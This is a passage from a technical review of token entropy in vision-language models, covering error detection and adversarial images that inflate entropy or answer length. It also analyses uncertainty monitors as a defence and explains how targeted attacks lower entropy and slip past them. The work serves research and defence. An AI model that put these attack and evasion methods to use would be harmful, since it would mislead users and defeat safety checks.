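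They also used the uncertain tokens to improve training. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, a model writes several answers to each problem, and the training makes tokens from right answers more likely and tokens from wrong answers less likely. They applied these updates only to the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy. On the 2024 AIME problems, Qwen3-32B scored 7.7 points higher than it did with training on all tokens, and Qwen3-14B scored 5.2 points higher. The smaller Qwen3-8B did about equally well either way, and training on the other 80% of tokens gave much worse results. These experiments show that uncertain tokens are a good place to change a model's reasoning, but not that an answer with many uncertain tokens is likely to be wrong.

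### Uncertain, meaningful and influential tokens

The alternative to a high-entropy token may mean the same thing, which researchers can test by comparing the meaning of the two versions. It may also have no effect on the rest of the answer, which they can test by inserting the alternative and letting the model continue.

| Choice of token | Is the model uncertain? | Does the choice change the meaning? | Does it change what follows? |
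|---|---|---|---|
| "photo" or "picture" | Yes | No | Usually not |
| "left" or "right" as the last word of an answer | Yes | Yes | No, because nothing follows |
| An opening bracket or "by" in the GSM8K problem | Yes | Not by itself | Yes |
| "pouch", written with near certainty about a bag | No | Yes | Probably, if someone inserts "bag" |

Few of the tokens a model is uncertain about set the direction of its reasoning. In text models, *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy to the tokens used to plan the next steps. Most planning tokens had high entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. Many of the other high-entropy tokens only varied the phrasing.

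*Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a model splitting its probability between "company" and "company's", which produces high entropy although either word leads to the same reasoning. The paper uses entropy only to find candidate tokens. It then replaces each one and has the model regenerate the text that follows to see whether the change matters, much as Bigelow and colleagues did at every token.

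A method that takes less compute is to count uncertain tokens only if they appear on a list of meaningful words. *ARES* (2025), a training method for multimodal models, takes the 5% of tokens with the highest entropy and keeps those on a list of words such as "but" and "therefore". The list leaves out digits and option letters, which suits the method's purpose of measuring how much a model explores different lines of reasoning. A monitor using the same list would miss a model's uncertainty about a number read from a chart.

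### Errors after transition words in VLMs

Qian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Pivot Points and Visual Anchoring*, looked for where VLMs start to make false statements while reasoning about a picture. They sampled 700 questions from RealWorldQA, which covers everyday scenes, and 1,000 from MathVista, and counted a token as high-entropy if its entropy exceeded 1.0. More than 70% of transition words, such as "therefore" and "however", were high-entropy, and more than 70% of the errors began immediately after high-entropy transitions.

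The second figure is the share of errors that follow a transition, so a model could still get through most transitions without making an error. Qian and colleagues also report that errors were three times as frequent around transition words as in ordinary description. If they measured both figures over the same text, the passages they counted as following a transition must have made up at least 44% of it. An alarm at every such passage would therefore cover at least that share of the response.

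The models seldom corrected themselves after going wrong. They reconsidered their reasoning on their own in only four of 63 cases. When prompted to reconsider, they corrected the error in eight of 72 cases. Attention to the image fell at the transition and stayed low even when the model wrote a phrase such as "Let me check".

### Whether uncertain tokens depend on the image

In *Rethinking Token-Level Policy Optimization for Multimodal Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Kuang and colleagues (2026) found that the tokens Qwen2.5-VL-3B was uncertain about were not the ones where it relied on the image. They had the model write eight responses to each question in Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams. They then ran the same responses through the model without the image and measured how much its internal representation of each token changed.

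The researchers compared high-entropy tokens with visually grounded tokens, whose internal representations most resembled those of the image. The visually grounded tokens were mostly names of shapes and words for positions, while the high-entropy tokens were often words for checking, correcting or analysing. Removing the image changed the visually grounded tokens far more, but the comparison favours them because the researchers had selected them for their similarity to the image.

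High-entropy tokens depend on the image more than tokens in general do. *Reflection Anchors for Propagation-Aware Visual Retention in Long-Chain Multimodal Reasoning* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much Qwen3-VL-2B's next-token distributions changed on 500 questions when the model could not use the image. The average change (KL divergence) was 0.30 for the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy and 0.06 for the 20% with the lowest. Noise in the image also affected high-entropy tokens more than randomly chosen ones.

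Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Is Not Enough*, measured how many image-sensitive tokens also have high entropy. They added noise to images and classed the 20% of tokens whose distributions changed most as image-sensitive. The 20% of tokens with the highest entropy included 59% of these, compared with the 20% expected by chance. The other 41% had lower entropy, in some cases because the image had ruled out the alternatives and made the model confident.

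These results explain how errors can start at uncertain tokens that depend only partly on the picture. At "however", the model is choosing how to continue its argument, and the preceding text strongly influences that choice. The next words may make a claim about the picture, which can be false if the model relies on its own text without consulting the image again. The entropy at "however" indicates a risk of error, but it doesn't measure uncertainty about what the picture shows. The model can also confidently misread a label with no high-entropy token nearby.

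The difference also affects training. Jin and colleagues repeated the method of training only on the most uncertain fifth of tokens, using Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The model averaged 56.5% on seven visual benchmarks, slightly below the 57.1% from training on all tokens. Choosing tokens for both entropy and sensitivity to the image raised the average to 58.8%. In *Boosting RL-Based Visual Reasoning with Selective Adversarial Entropy Intervention*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) leave out the most and least uncertain tokens when they alter training images to raise a model's entropy.

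Entropy may predict errors better at tokens that depend strongly on the image. Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Reinforcing Multimodal Reasoning via Token-Level Perception-Grounded Advantage Estimation*, collected 12,800 responses from Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 100 questions. In right answers, entropy fell steadily as tokens became more dependent on the image. In wrong answers it stayed high, which may mean the model was using the image but remained uncertain about what it showed.

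They then used the right answers to establish a normal range of entropy and image dependence for each word. In wrong answers, 7.64% of tokens fell far outside that range, mostly because their entropy was unusually high. Three annotators examined 200 of these tokens and classified 68.5% as errors of perception, 18.8% as errors of reasoning and only 3.7% as harmless. But all 200 came from answers already known to be wrong, and the normal range came from right answers to the same question, so a monitor would have neither kind of information for a new question.

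When a task requires the model to write its visual judgement as numbers, the uncertainty appears in the answer itself. *The Role of Entropy in Visual Grounding* (2025) found many high-entropy tokens in both the reasoning and the answers of a VLM trained to locate objects. In *Learning Where to Look*, the coordinates that a model wrote to zoom in on part of an image had an average entropy of 0.522, more than twice that of its reasoning tokens.

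### What an average hides

Suppose a model writes a 50-token report on a scan. It is equally inclined to write "left" or "right" for the affected kidney, which gives that token an entropy of 0.69 nats. The other 49 tokens have 0.02 each. The mean is

(49 × 0.02 + 0.69) / 50 = 0.033

If the model had been sure of the side as well, the mean would have been 0.02.

Suppose instead that the model is certain of the side but equally likely to call the scan a "photo" or a "picture". The mean is again 0.033. The table adds a report with two harmless choices of this kind and compares the mean with the maximum and semantic entropy.

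| What the model is unsure about | Mean entropy | Maximum entropy | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.020 | 0.02 | about 0 |
| "left" or "right" | 0.033 | 0.69 | about 0.69 |
| "photo" or "picture" | 0.033 | 0.69 | about 0 |
| Two harmless choices of wording | 0.047 | 0.69 | about 0 |

A gate based on the mean would reject the report with two harmless choices before the report that might name the wrong kidney. Using the maximum avoids the dilution from averaging but gives all three uncertain reports the same score. Semantic entropy distinguishes them but requires sampling several reports.

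### Weighting tokens by their relevance

Duan, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Shifting Attention to Relevance*, proposed giving more weight to tokens that carry more of the meaning. They delete each token in turn and use a separate model to compare the shortened answer with the original. The less similar the two are, the more relevant the token. Dividing each relevance score by their sum gives weights that add up to 1, and the uncertainty of the answer is

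u = Σ (weight of token) × (−log p of token)

In one example, the question asks for the ratio of an object's mass to its volume, and the model answers "density of an object". Deleting "density" removes the answer, while deleting "of" changes little. Yet "of" can have a large −log p because the model might have phrased the answer differently. In tests of the text model OPT-13B on questions about short passages, tokens with little relevance accounted for most of the total uncertainty, partly because there were so many of them.

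Suppose that "left" receives half of the total weight in the scan report and "photo" receives 1%. A token with a probability of 0.5 also has a −log p of 0.69, so the same figures apply. The score is now 0.36 when the uncertainty is about the side and 0.027 when it is about "photo".

The measured benefit was smaller than this example suggests. Across four text models and two sets of questions, relevance weighting had an average AUROC of 0.678, compared with 0.644 for the length-normalised score. But adding up −log p over the tokens without any weights reached 0.675, so most of the improvement could have come from not dividing by length. A variant that compares whole sampled answers with one another instead of weighting tokens reached 0.727.

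Deleting a token also doesn't show whether its likely alternatives would have meant something else. Claim-conditioned probability, one of the methods that Hoche and colleagues describe, checks this directly. A language model identifies which of the most likely alternatives agree with the written token and which contradict it. The score is the share of their combined probability held by the tokens that agree. It is 1 for "photo" and "picture", so the choice between them adds no uncertainty, and 0.5 for "left" and "right" if the two are equally likely.

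For VLMs, Hoche and colleagues propose weighting each token's uncertainty by how much the token depends on the image. They measure this dependence either by how much the next-token distribution changes when they remove the image or by how much attention the model gives to the image. They report that the weighted scores often performed better than unweighted ones.

The approach has a weakness when a model answers from habit. The paper's example is a model that confidently calls a blue orange orange. In a longer answer, the wrong word gets little weight if the model would have written it without the picture. In a one-word answer, the weighting has no effect because that word receives all the weight.

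### Using the whole distribution of entropies

Two answers with the same mean token entropy can have it spread differently across their tokens. In one 50-token answer, every token might have 0.033 nats, while in another, one token has 0.69 and the other 49 have 0.02. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such differences help to detect errors. It compared token entropies in right and wrong answers from ten text models on eight sets of questions. The two distributions differed significantly in shape for all 80 combinations of model and question set, even with the difference in means removed. With so many tokens, however, even a small difference can be statistically significant.

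Their score combines the mean entropy of an answer with its maximum:

score = √(F(mean) × F(maximum))

F(x) is the share of tokens in a reference set of answers whose entropy is no higher than x. Suppose that 55% of the reference tokens are at or below 0.02 nats, 58% are at or below 0.033, and 80% are at or below 0.69. The report with no uncertain token then scores 0.55. The report with uncertainty between "left" and "right" and the one with uncertainty between "photo" and "picture" both score 0.68, because the score depends on the size of each entropy and not on which word is uncertain.

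Using the score instead of mean entropy improved error detection only slightly. Averaged over the eight sets of questions, the AUROC rose from 0.660 to 0.665 for Llama-3-8B and from 0.674 to 0.678 for GPT-4o-mini. Villani and colleagues computed the reference distribution from the same answers on which they tested the score. They add that the score works less well on answers of fewer than ten tokens, which are common in visual question answering, and that it misses errors the model makes confidently.

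## Attacks that maximise entropy, and why they weighted every token equally

An entropy-maximising attack alters an image to make the model's next-token distributions as spread out as possible. The attacker must choose how much weight to give each token of the answer. An influential attack from January 2024 weighted them all equally, even though a model assigns a probability close to 1 to most of the tokens it writes. Equal weighting suited that attack's purpose, but the tokens' influence was much less equal than their weights.

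### Verbose images

Gao, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Inducing High Energy-Latency of Large Vision-Language Models with Verbose Images*, tried to make VLMs waste time and electricity. The use of both rises almost in proportion to the length of the answer, so the researchers looked for pixel changes that would make a model's answers longer. They had full access to four open models and changed each pixel by at most 8/255.

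Their objective had three parts. The first lowered the probability of the end token, which a model produces to finish its answer. The second raised the entropy of the next-token distributions, and the third made the model's internal representations of its tokens more varied. The table gives averages over 1,000 COCO photographs. An invented object is one the model mentioned that was not in the picture.

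| Model | Tokens, original image | Tokens, altered image | Increase | Invented objects, original | Invented objects, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 10 | 319 | 32 times | 11% | 80% |
| BLIP-2 | 9 | 227 | 26 times | 12% | 52% |
| InstructBLIP | 64 | 140 | 2.2 times | 24% | 56% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 45 | 321 | 7.1 times | 19% | 47% |

Across the four models, the average answer grew from 32 tokens to 252, making it 7.9 times as long. On images from ImageNet, another dataset, it became 8.6 times as long. Random noise barely changed the length.

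The factor of about eight is a ratio of averages, and it depends on the operator's limit on answer length. Gao and colleagues used a limit of 512 tokens. BLIP-2's answers to altered images averaged 62 tokens with a limit of 128, and 418 with a limit of 1,024. Individual answers tended to be either very long or short, and in some of the short ones the model apologised that it could not describe the image. Making one altered image took about 200 times as much energy as BLIP-2's reply to it, so an attacker would have to use the same image many times before the replies used more energy than making the image did.

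The method still works on somewhat newer models. *LingoLoop Attack* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested it on two Qwen2.5-VL models and InternVL3-8B and got descriptions about four to eight times as long as usual. *An Image Is Worth Ten Thousand Words* (Luo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found a roughly fivefold increase in length for Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-1.5.

### How the objective adds up the tokens

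Gao and colleagues wrote the entropy part of their objective as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For each of the answer's N tokens, they measured how far the next-token distribution was from a uniform one, in which every token in the vocabulary is equally likely. They then tried to minimise the sum of these divergences.

With V tokens in the vocabulary, each has a probability of 1/V under the uniform distribution. The divergence at one position is therefore

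KL = Σ p log(p ÷ 1/V) = log V + Σ p log p = log V − H

This is a standard identity, which *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) also uses. Adding it up over the answer gives

total = N log V − ΣH

For a given text, N log V is constant, so reducing the total is the same as increasing the sum of the entropies. That sum weights every token equally.

The eight-token sentence "The fruit in the image is strawberry.", with an entropy of 0.80 nats at "strawberry" and 0.02 at each other token, has a total entropy of 0.94 nats. With a vocabulary of 262,000, log V is 12.48, so the objective is 8 × 12.48 − 0.94 = 98.9. Raising the entropy of either "strawberry" or "the" by 0.1 nats lowers the objective by 0.1. The two changes count equally, although only the first concerns what the picture shows.

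Taken literally, this total would favour short answers, because each extra token adds almost 12.5 to it. This doesn't matter in practice, because the length of an answer does not vary smoothly with the pixels. The gradient is therefore computed with the text held fixed, and measures only how the entropies would change with the pixels.

### What the entropy term contributed

To find out what each part of the objective was worth, Gao and colleagues ran the attack on BLIP-2 with some parts switched off.

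| Parts of the objective in use | Tokens, COCO | Tokens, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None (original image) | 9 | 8 |
| End token only | 119 | 148 |
| Entropy only | 140 | 161 |
| Varied representations only | 104 | 129 |
| All except entropy | 151 | 152 |
| All except end token | 177 | 206 |
| All except varied representations | 178 | 218 |
| All | 227 | 251 |

Of the objective's three parts, entropy was the most effective on its own, and removing it shortened the answers most. Raising entropy lengthened answers even when the objective had no term for length or the end token, probably because a model that departs from its usual short caption is also less likely to stop where it usually would.

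These figures come from one small model, and a later result suggests they may not carry over to others. On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Fu and colleagues got an average of 328 tokens with the full verbose-image method. When they only lowered the end token's probability, evenly at every position, they got 844. The two attacks came from different implementations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the entropy term. Still, it suggests that entropy is not always the most useful part of the attack, and may even hinder an attacker who wants long answers.

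### The reasons for equal weights

Gao and colleagues argue that an objective built on particular output tokens is hard to optimise, because VLMs usually sample their answers and the same image can produce a different text each time. The eighth token may be "strawberry" in one answer and "a" in the next. They also point out that nobody can tell in advance where an answer will end, so they lower the end token's probability at every position. They don't apply this reasoning to the entropy term, but it seems fair to infer that they spread it over all positions for the same reason.

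The verbose images paper allows a rough check of this argument because it compares its method with NICGSlowDown, an earlier attack on image-captioning models that works against the particular tokens the model would have written. If sampling weakens such an attack, the attack should do relatively better under greedy decoding, where the answer doesn't vary. On BLIP-2 and COCO, NICGSlowDown produced 104 tokens with sampling and 195 with greedy decoding, while verbose images produced 227 and 324. The gap narrowed from 2.2 times to 1.7 times. Sampling therefore explains at most part of the difference, and the two attacks also differ in other ways.

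Sampling also doesn't force an attacker to use equal weights. An attacker can't fix the eighth token's weight in advance, but can fix a rule that assigns weights to whatever text the model writes. Writing that rule requires working out which words matter. Fu and colleagues did this for the end token. They found that a model is much more likely to stop after punctuation than after an adjective, and they criticised verbose images for weighting every position equally. Weighting positions by the preceding word's part of speech raised the average length by 10%, from 844 to 927 tokens, although the limit of 1,024 tokens left little room for more.

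Equal weights probably looked adequate to Gao and colleagues because of their attack's purpose, though this is an inference. An attacker who wants a long or rambling answer doesn't care which word first goes off course, and generating an extra "the" uses about as much electricity as generating an extra "strawberry". An attacker who wanted to change one fact, such as which kidney is diseased, would have good reason to target the word that states it.

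Gao and colleagues probably also weighted every token equally because it was simpler, though they don't state this reason either. A plain sum needs no theory of which tokens matter. Duan and colleagues had already proposed weighting tokens by relevance in 2023, but to detect errors in text models. Most of the evidence that a few uncertain tokens steer a model's reasoning came after Gao and colleagues' work.

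Luo and colleagues argue that objectives like this one can't capture how the answer will develop, because they rely on probabilities from a single pass through the model. Once the altered image changes an early word, the later words change too, and the entropies computed for the old text no longer apply. This problem remains however the tokens are weighted.

### An attack on the first token alone

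Not every attack that maximises entropy weighted all tokens equally. In *Adversarial Confusion Attack* (2026, first posted in November 2025), Hoscilowicz and Janicki raised the entropy of only the first answer token. They wanted to stop models from making sense of a picture at all, and they suggest that website owners could use such images to keep AI agents from operating on their pages.

They don't explain why they chose the first token, but choosing it avoids the problem with sampling. The first token's distribution depends only on the image and the prompt, so it is the same whatever answer the model then samples. They computed entropy over the 50 most likely tokens and averaged it over several small open models.

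They measured success by dividing the entropy for the altered image by the entropy for the original or for a copy with random noise, whichever was higher. A ratio of 1 means the attack did no better than that baseline. The table gives the best average from each set of tests, all of which used a screenshot of the BBC's home page.

| Models tested | No limit on pixel changes | Changes of at most 1% of the range |
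|---|---|---|
| The models used to make the image | 5.08 | 2.30 |
| Models not used to make the image | 1.65 | 1.13 |

Attackers with full access to a model more than doubled its entropy on average, even with image changes too small to see, though the factor ranged from 1.28 for LLaVA-1.6 to 3.15 for Qwen3-VL. Equally small changes barely raised the entropy of models that the attackers hadn't used.

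When an attacker with full access could change only a patch covering about 8% of the picture, with no limit on the size of the changes, the ratio was 1.94. It was 3.05 in the first version of the paper, which used a different web page and a patch covering a similar share of it. Hoscilowicz and Janicki saw no substantial differences between websites, but the gap between the two versions suggests the patch figures are rough.

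They also showed altered images to seven commercial models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Amazon. With no limit on the changes, four of the seven described something unrelated to the web page in at least one test. GPT-5.1, for example, reported a dramatic moment in a soccer match. Grok 4 refused to answer, and Gemini 3.0 described the picture as corrupted static or noise. With changes of at most 1%, the attack failed on all seven.

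The attack therefore transferred to commercial models only when its changes were large enough for a person to notice. This may be due more to the method than to the strength of the models, since Hoscilowicz and Janicki describe their optimisation technique as basic. Yuan and colleagues, who attacked the image encoder instead of maximising entropy, often misled newer commercial models, though with about six times the 1% budget.

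The first word of an image description is often "The", "This" or "A". Uncertainty about which of these words to use can't make a model describe a news site as a soccer match. More likely, the pixel changes that make the first word uncertain also alter how the model represents the whole image, which makes the rest of the description less accurate. No part of an image corresponds to only one token of the answer, so an attack aimed at a single token affects the others too.

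### Confident hallucination and collapse

Hoscilowicz and Janicki sorted the failures they saw into five kinds:

- The model says that it can't see the image.
- It gets the general subject right but the details wrong, or says little of use.
- It switches to another language without being asked.
- It confidently describes things that are not there.
- It collapses into incoherent text and repetition.

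When attacks had full access to the model and altered the whole image, collapse usually came with the highest entropy. Confident hallucinations and wrong details came with smaller increases in entropy. When attacks used patches, the kind of failure had little relation to entropy. Commercial models never collapsed or claimed to be unable to see. They mostly produced confident hallucinations or changed language.

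At its strongest, an attack that maximises entropy produces gibberish, which a user would notice at once. The outputs most likely to fool somebody came from images that raised entropy less. They observed this pattern but give no correlation or count for it. They also measured entropy only at the first token. A model stuck in a loop can be almost certain of each next word, so high entropy at the start of a collapsed answer doesn't mean the rest was uncertain.

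### How strongly the entropy of a token responds

Even when an attack weights every token's entropy equally, some tokens influence the pixel changes more than others. The attacker follows the gradient, and a token contributes to the gradient only as far as its entropy responds to small changes in the pixels.

A token's logit, z, is its score before the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Raising the logit of token v raises the probability of v and lowers the others:

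∂p_w/∂z_v = p_w (1[w = v] − p_v)

Here 1[w = v] is 1 if w and v are the same token and 0 otherwise. The derivative of −p log p is −(log p + 1), so the chain rule gives the response of the entropy:

∂H/∂z_v = −Σ_w (log p_w + 1) p_w (1[w = v] − p_v)

= −p_v (log p_v + 1) + p_v (1 − H)

= −p_v (log p_v + H)

The second line uses Σ p = 1 and Σ p log p = −H. The derivation follows *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026), a paper about training language models.

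*STARE* (2026), another paper on training, puts the result in a form that is easier to read:

∂H/∂z_v = p_v (s_v − H)

The surprisal s_v is −log p_v, and entropy is the average surprisal. Raising a token's logit therefore raises the entropy only if that token is more surprising than average. In the strawberry example, the responses are −0.31 for "strawberry", +0.16 for "raspberry" and +0.15 for "apple". To raise the entropy, the attacker has to lower the logit for "strawberry" and raise the other two.

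The table shows the response when only two tokens are possible. Its size is the same for both of them.

| Probability of the likelier token | Entropy in nats | Size of the response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 0.999 | 0.008 | 0.007 |

The response is strongest when the model clearly favours one option but still has some doubt. It falls to zero at an even split, where the entropy of a two-way choice is at its maximum. It also shrinks towards zero near a uniform distribution over any number of options, and *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* explains that 32-bit arithmetic can round the small remaining gradient to zero. A distribution over a whole vocabulary is seldom close to uniform, but near-even choices between two words are common.

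At the other end, a nearly certain token hardly responds, because the formula implies that the response of any single logit can't exceed the entropy at that position. In the mathematics answers that Wang, Yu and colleagues analysed, about half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01 nats. In the first step of an attack on such a text, no logit at those tokens could have a response above 0.01, compared with 0.22 for a choice between two tokens where one has a probability of 0.83. The gradient therefore gives little weight to the most predictable tokens, even though the objective gives them full weight.

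However, it doesn't pick out the tokens that matter most to the reader. In the earlier example of a 50-token scan report, the model gives "left" and "right" a probability of 0.5 each, and the other 49 tokens have 0.02 nats of entropy each. The response at "left" is zero. If each of the other tokens is also a choice between two options, each has a response of about 0.017. An attack on the summed entropy would therefore start by raising the entropy of the 49 harmless tokens, not that of the token that identifies the kidney.

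These proportions change as the attack goes on. A token that starts at 0.99 responds weakly, but once the attack pushes it down to 0.9, it responds four times as strongly. Tokens that reach an even split stop responding. A nearly certain token can therefore become important after many small steps.

The response to the logits is also only half of the calculation. By the chain rule, a token's influence on a pixel is

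Σ_v (∂H/∂z_v) × (∂z_v/∂pixel)

The second factor depends on the rest of the network. It is large where the next word depends mainly on the picture and small where it depends mainly on grammar. A fairly certain "strawberry" whose logits shift a lot with the picture can have more influence than an uncertain "however" whose logits hardly move. Gong and colleagues found that noise in an image affects high-entropy tokens more than randomly chosen ones, so the second factor is probably larger for uncertain tokens on average. But we can't tell how much influence a particular token has from the first factor alone.

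### Concentrating on a fifth of the tokens

In *Few Tokens Matter*, He, Tian and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier entropy-based attacks were built on the implicit assumption that every token contributes equally to a model's instability. They propose targeting only the most uncertain tokens. They have since revised the paper and retitled it *High-Entropy Tokens as Multimodal Failure Points in Vision-Language Models* (2025).

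According to the revised abstract by He et al., attacks on the roughly 20% of positions in an answer with high entropy damaged its meaning about as much as attacks on all positions. This held in several open VLMs with different designs. They conclude that these tokens account for a disproportionate share of the attack's effect. They also report that such tokens recur across models and that attacks on them transfer to some extent.

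Their full method succeeded in 93–95% of cases on three open models and produced harmful output in 30.2–38.6%. The first version of the abstract claimed that selective attacks turned 35–49% of harmless outputs into harmful ones, while the revised version gives an unsafe share of 20–31%. The revision also replaced a claim about "substantially smaller budgets" with one about optimising fewer positions in the text, which doesn't mean changing the image less.

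The description of earlier work is too sweeping in two ways. The Adversarial Confusion Attack, posted a month before the first version, did not maximise entropy at every step. And an attacker can sum the entropies of all tokens without assuming that each contributes equally. The sum is the attacker's objective, and some tokens contribute more to its gradient than others. An attack on all positions may already have got much of its effect from the same minority of tokens, which would explain why dropping the rest made little difference.

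### Comparisons that would test the claim

Uncertain tokens could plausibly be weak points, since changing such tokens in text models can redirect an answer even without an attacker. But matching the full attack with a fifth of the tokens doesn't show that these tokens are special, because any fifth might work as well. Hoscilowicz and Janicki got large effects from the first token alone, which they didn't choose for its entropy. To test whether choosing uncertain tokens matters, researchers would have to attack other sets of tokens on the same images, with the same pixel budget and the same amount of computation.

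| Tokens attacked | What it would mean if the damage matched the full attack |
|---|---|
| A random fifth | The choice of tokens matters little |
| The fifth with the lowest entropy | High entropy is not necessary |
| The four fifths left over | The influence is not concentrated in the uncertain fifth |
| A random fifth from the same places in the answer | Position could explain the result without entropy |

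The last comparison matters because changing an early token can disrupt more of the text that follows. If uncertain tokens tend to come at the start of a sentence or reasoning step, an attack on them could do more damage simply because of their position.

A poor result from attacking the low-entropy fifth of tokens would be hard to interpret. When a token is nearly certain, the gradient of its entropy is small, so an attack on entropy might fail for that reason alone. Those tokens could still be good targets for an attacker with another objective, such as making the model write a particular wrong word. Researchers would have to check that the attack had changed the chosen tokens before concluding that changing them does no harm.

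If nearly every attack succeeds, the results could also hide a real difference between attacking a well-chosen fifth of the tokens and attacking a badly chosen fifth. The comparison would be more informative at a smaller attack budget, where the attack on all tokens succeeds only about half the time.

The closest thing to such a test comes from research on training. Yu and colleagues altered images to raise a model's entropy so that it would generate more varied solutions during training. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on geometry problems and then measured its accuracy on new ones.

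| Training images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unaltered only | 52.5% |
| Some with random noise (best setting) | 53.4% |
| Some altered to raise the entropy of all tokens | 53.9% |
| Some altered to raise the entropy of all but the most and least uncertain tokens | 55.0% |

They left out the least uncertain tokens because these rarely affect the direction of the reasoning. They left out the most uncertain ones because disturbing a right answer at such a point may derail it, which is nearly the same reason He and colleagues attack those tokens. The results fit that view, but they measure what a model learned from altered images, not how much the images damaged its answers. Choosing tokens also improved accuracy by only about one percentage point. The experiment had three runs per method, and accuracy with all tokens varied by about half a point from run to run.

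## The argument for uncertainty as a check on hostile images

An attack that maximises entropy raises the same quantity that a confidence gate measures. This suggests a defence: monitor the model's uncertainty and flag any image that makes it unusually high. The argument for such a monitor has three premises:

1. An altered image that misleads the model also raises its uncertainty.
2. The monitor can tell this rise from the uncertainty that ordinary hard images cause.
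3. The attacker can't cheaply remove the rise.

An uncertainty monitor might catch a kind of attack that nobody has seen before, because setting its threshold takes only ordinary images. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), researchers often tailor other defences to particular attacks, and those defences may not work against others. The monitor also catches some of the model's errors on ordinary images, so it is useful even when there is no attacker. If it is based on token entropy rather than semantic entropy, it adds almost no computation.

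The evidence only partly supports the argument. Some attacks raise uncertainty, but others lower it. When attacks are rare, false alarms can outnumber correct ones by more than fifty to one.

### How the attacker's aim affects entropy

Attacks that maximise entropy are designed to raise the uncertainty that a check would measure. Hoscilowicz and Janicki more than doubled the entropy of the first token with such an attack. But most attackers want the model to give a wrong answer, and their attacks raise uncertainty only as a side effect, if at all.

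Consider an attacker who wants one particular sentence. The usual method is to change the pixels so as to reduce

loss = −Σ log p(target token)

where the sum runs over the tokens of that sentence. The loss reaches zero only if every target token has a probability of 1, and the entropy at every position is then zero too.

Entropy becomes small well before that point. If the target token has probability p, the other tokens share 1 − p. Entropy is lowest if one of them has all of that remainder, and highest if all of them share it equally. With a vocabulary of V tokens,

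lowest entropy = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

highest entropy = lowest entropy + (1 − p) log(V − 1)

The table gives both limits for Gemma 4's vocabulary of 262,000 tokens.

| Probability of the target token | Lowest entropy in nats | Highest entropy in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 6.93 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 1.57 |
| 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| 0.999 | 0.008 | 0.020 |

Once the attacker has raised a target token's probability to 0.99, the entropy at that position can't exceed 0.18 nats. An honest answer to the strawberry question had an entropy of 0.80 nats. A gate that rejects high entropy would therefore accept the attacker's token more readily than the honest answer. If the attacker stops earlier, as soon as greedy decoding produces the chosen sentence, the entropy may be much higher.

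An untargeted attack can first raise entropy and then lower it. Suppose the attack lowers only the logit of "strawberry", whose probability starts at 0.70, while "raspberry" stays twice as likely as "apple". Entropy rises from 0.80 to about 1.06 nats, peaking near the point where "raspberry" overtakes "strawberry". If the attack continues until the probability of "strawberry" is 0.01, entropy falls to 0.69, below its starting value. A monitor would therefore have the best chance of detecting an attack that stops just after the answer changes.

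Attacks on the image encoder change the token probabilities only indirectly, by making the visual tokens resemble those of another picture. The language model should be about as certain as it would be with that picture if the resemblance is close, but it might be less certain if the resemblance is poor.

### What attacks do to the uncertainty of CLIP

The clearest measurements come from CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with text and doesn't write answers. To classify a picture, the user supplies labels, such as "a photo of a dog". CLIP converts the picture and each label into lists of numbers and measures how similar the picture is to each label. Softmax then turns the similarities into one probability per label, so each picture has a single distribution and a single entropy.

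*Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (Lu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested CLIP on 16 datasets against three full-access attacks with a budget of only 1/255. Average accuracy fell from 64.5% to 3.5% under PGD, the standard many-step gradient attack, and to 0.5% under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks. (Another table in the paper gives 5.6% for AutoAttack.) On most of the datasets, entropy also fell under all three attacks, which is the opposite of what the monitor needs. The paper shows the size of these changes only in plots.

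*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) tested whether CLIP-style models' confidence in their top label could separate attacked images from clean ones. Across 45 combinations of model, dataset and attack, the AUROC ranged from 0.58 to nearly 1.00. For the same PGD attack on ViT-B/16, it was 0.67 on one dataset and 0.99 on another. The paper doesn't report whether the attacks raised or lowered confidence, so a high AUROC doesn't show that flagging low-confidence images would work.

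If an operator instead treated unusually high confidence as a warning, the check could also flag clear pictures of familiar objects. It would no longer catch ordinary mistakes, which tend to have higher entropy than correct answers.

Lu and colleagues propose retraining CLIP so that attacks no longer hide its uncertainty. Their method starts from a limitation of softmax, which preserves the relative strength of the labels but discards the total. They convert each similarity into a positive number that represents evidence for the label. Evidence of 7, 2 and 1 for three labels gives probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and so does evidence of 70, 20 and 10. To tell these cases apart, they use

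uncertainty from lack of evidence = number of labels / (total evidence + number of labels)

which is 0.23 in the first case and 0.03 in the second.

The method retrains the image encoder on attacked images alongside the originals. One part of the objective rewards the right label, and the other pulls the evidence for an attacked image towards that for the original, in both its proportions and its total. Unlike a simple monitor, the method therefore changes the model and needs examples of attacks.

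| Version of CLIP | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 0.5% |
| Retrained on attacked images to give the right label | 43.8% | 28.7% |
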